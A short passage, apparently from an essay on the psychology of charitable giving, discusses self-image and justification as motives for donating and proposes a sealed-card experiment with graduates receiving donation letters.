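| Opera customers give more if they have to tick a box to refuse | either | the box makes the refusal explicit to both |

The ticket sales are the best evidence for self-image among the findings that need no outside audience, because the discount changed what the purchase revealed about the buyer without changing the donation. The students' excuses also fit a need for justification, and people can avoid information to keep from feeling sorry for someone.

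None of these experiments added a larger gift to the menu in private, so they can't show whether self-image would make the graduate refuse. A charity could test this by enclosing a card with some of its letters and asking graduates to record on it the suggested amounts and what they gave. They would seal the card in an envelope addressed to themselves, and a third party would mail it back unopened a year later. The card would help them remember the decision without informing anyone else. If self-image causes the reversal, adding $100 to the letter should increase refusals more among graduates who get the card than among those who don't.
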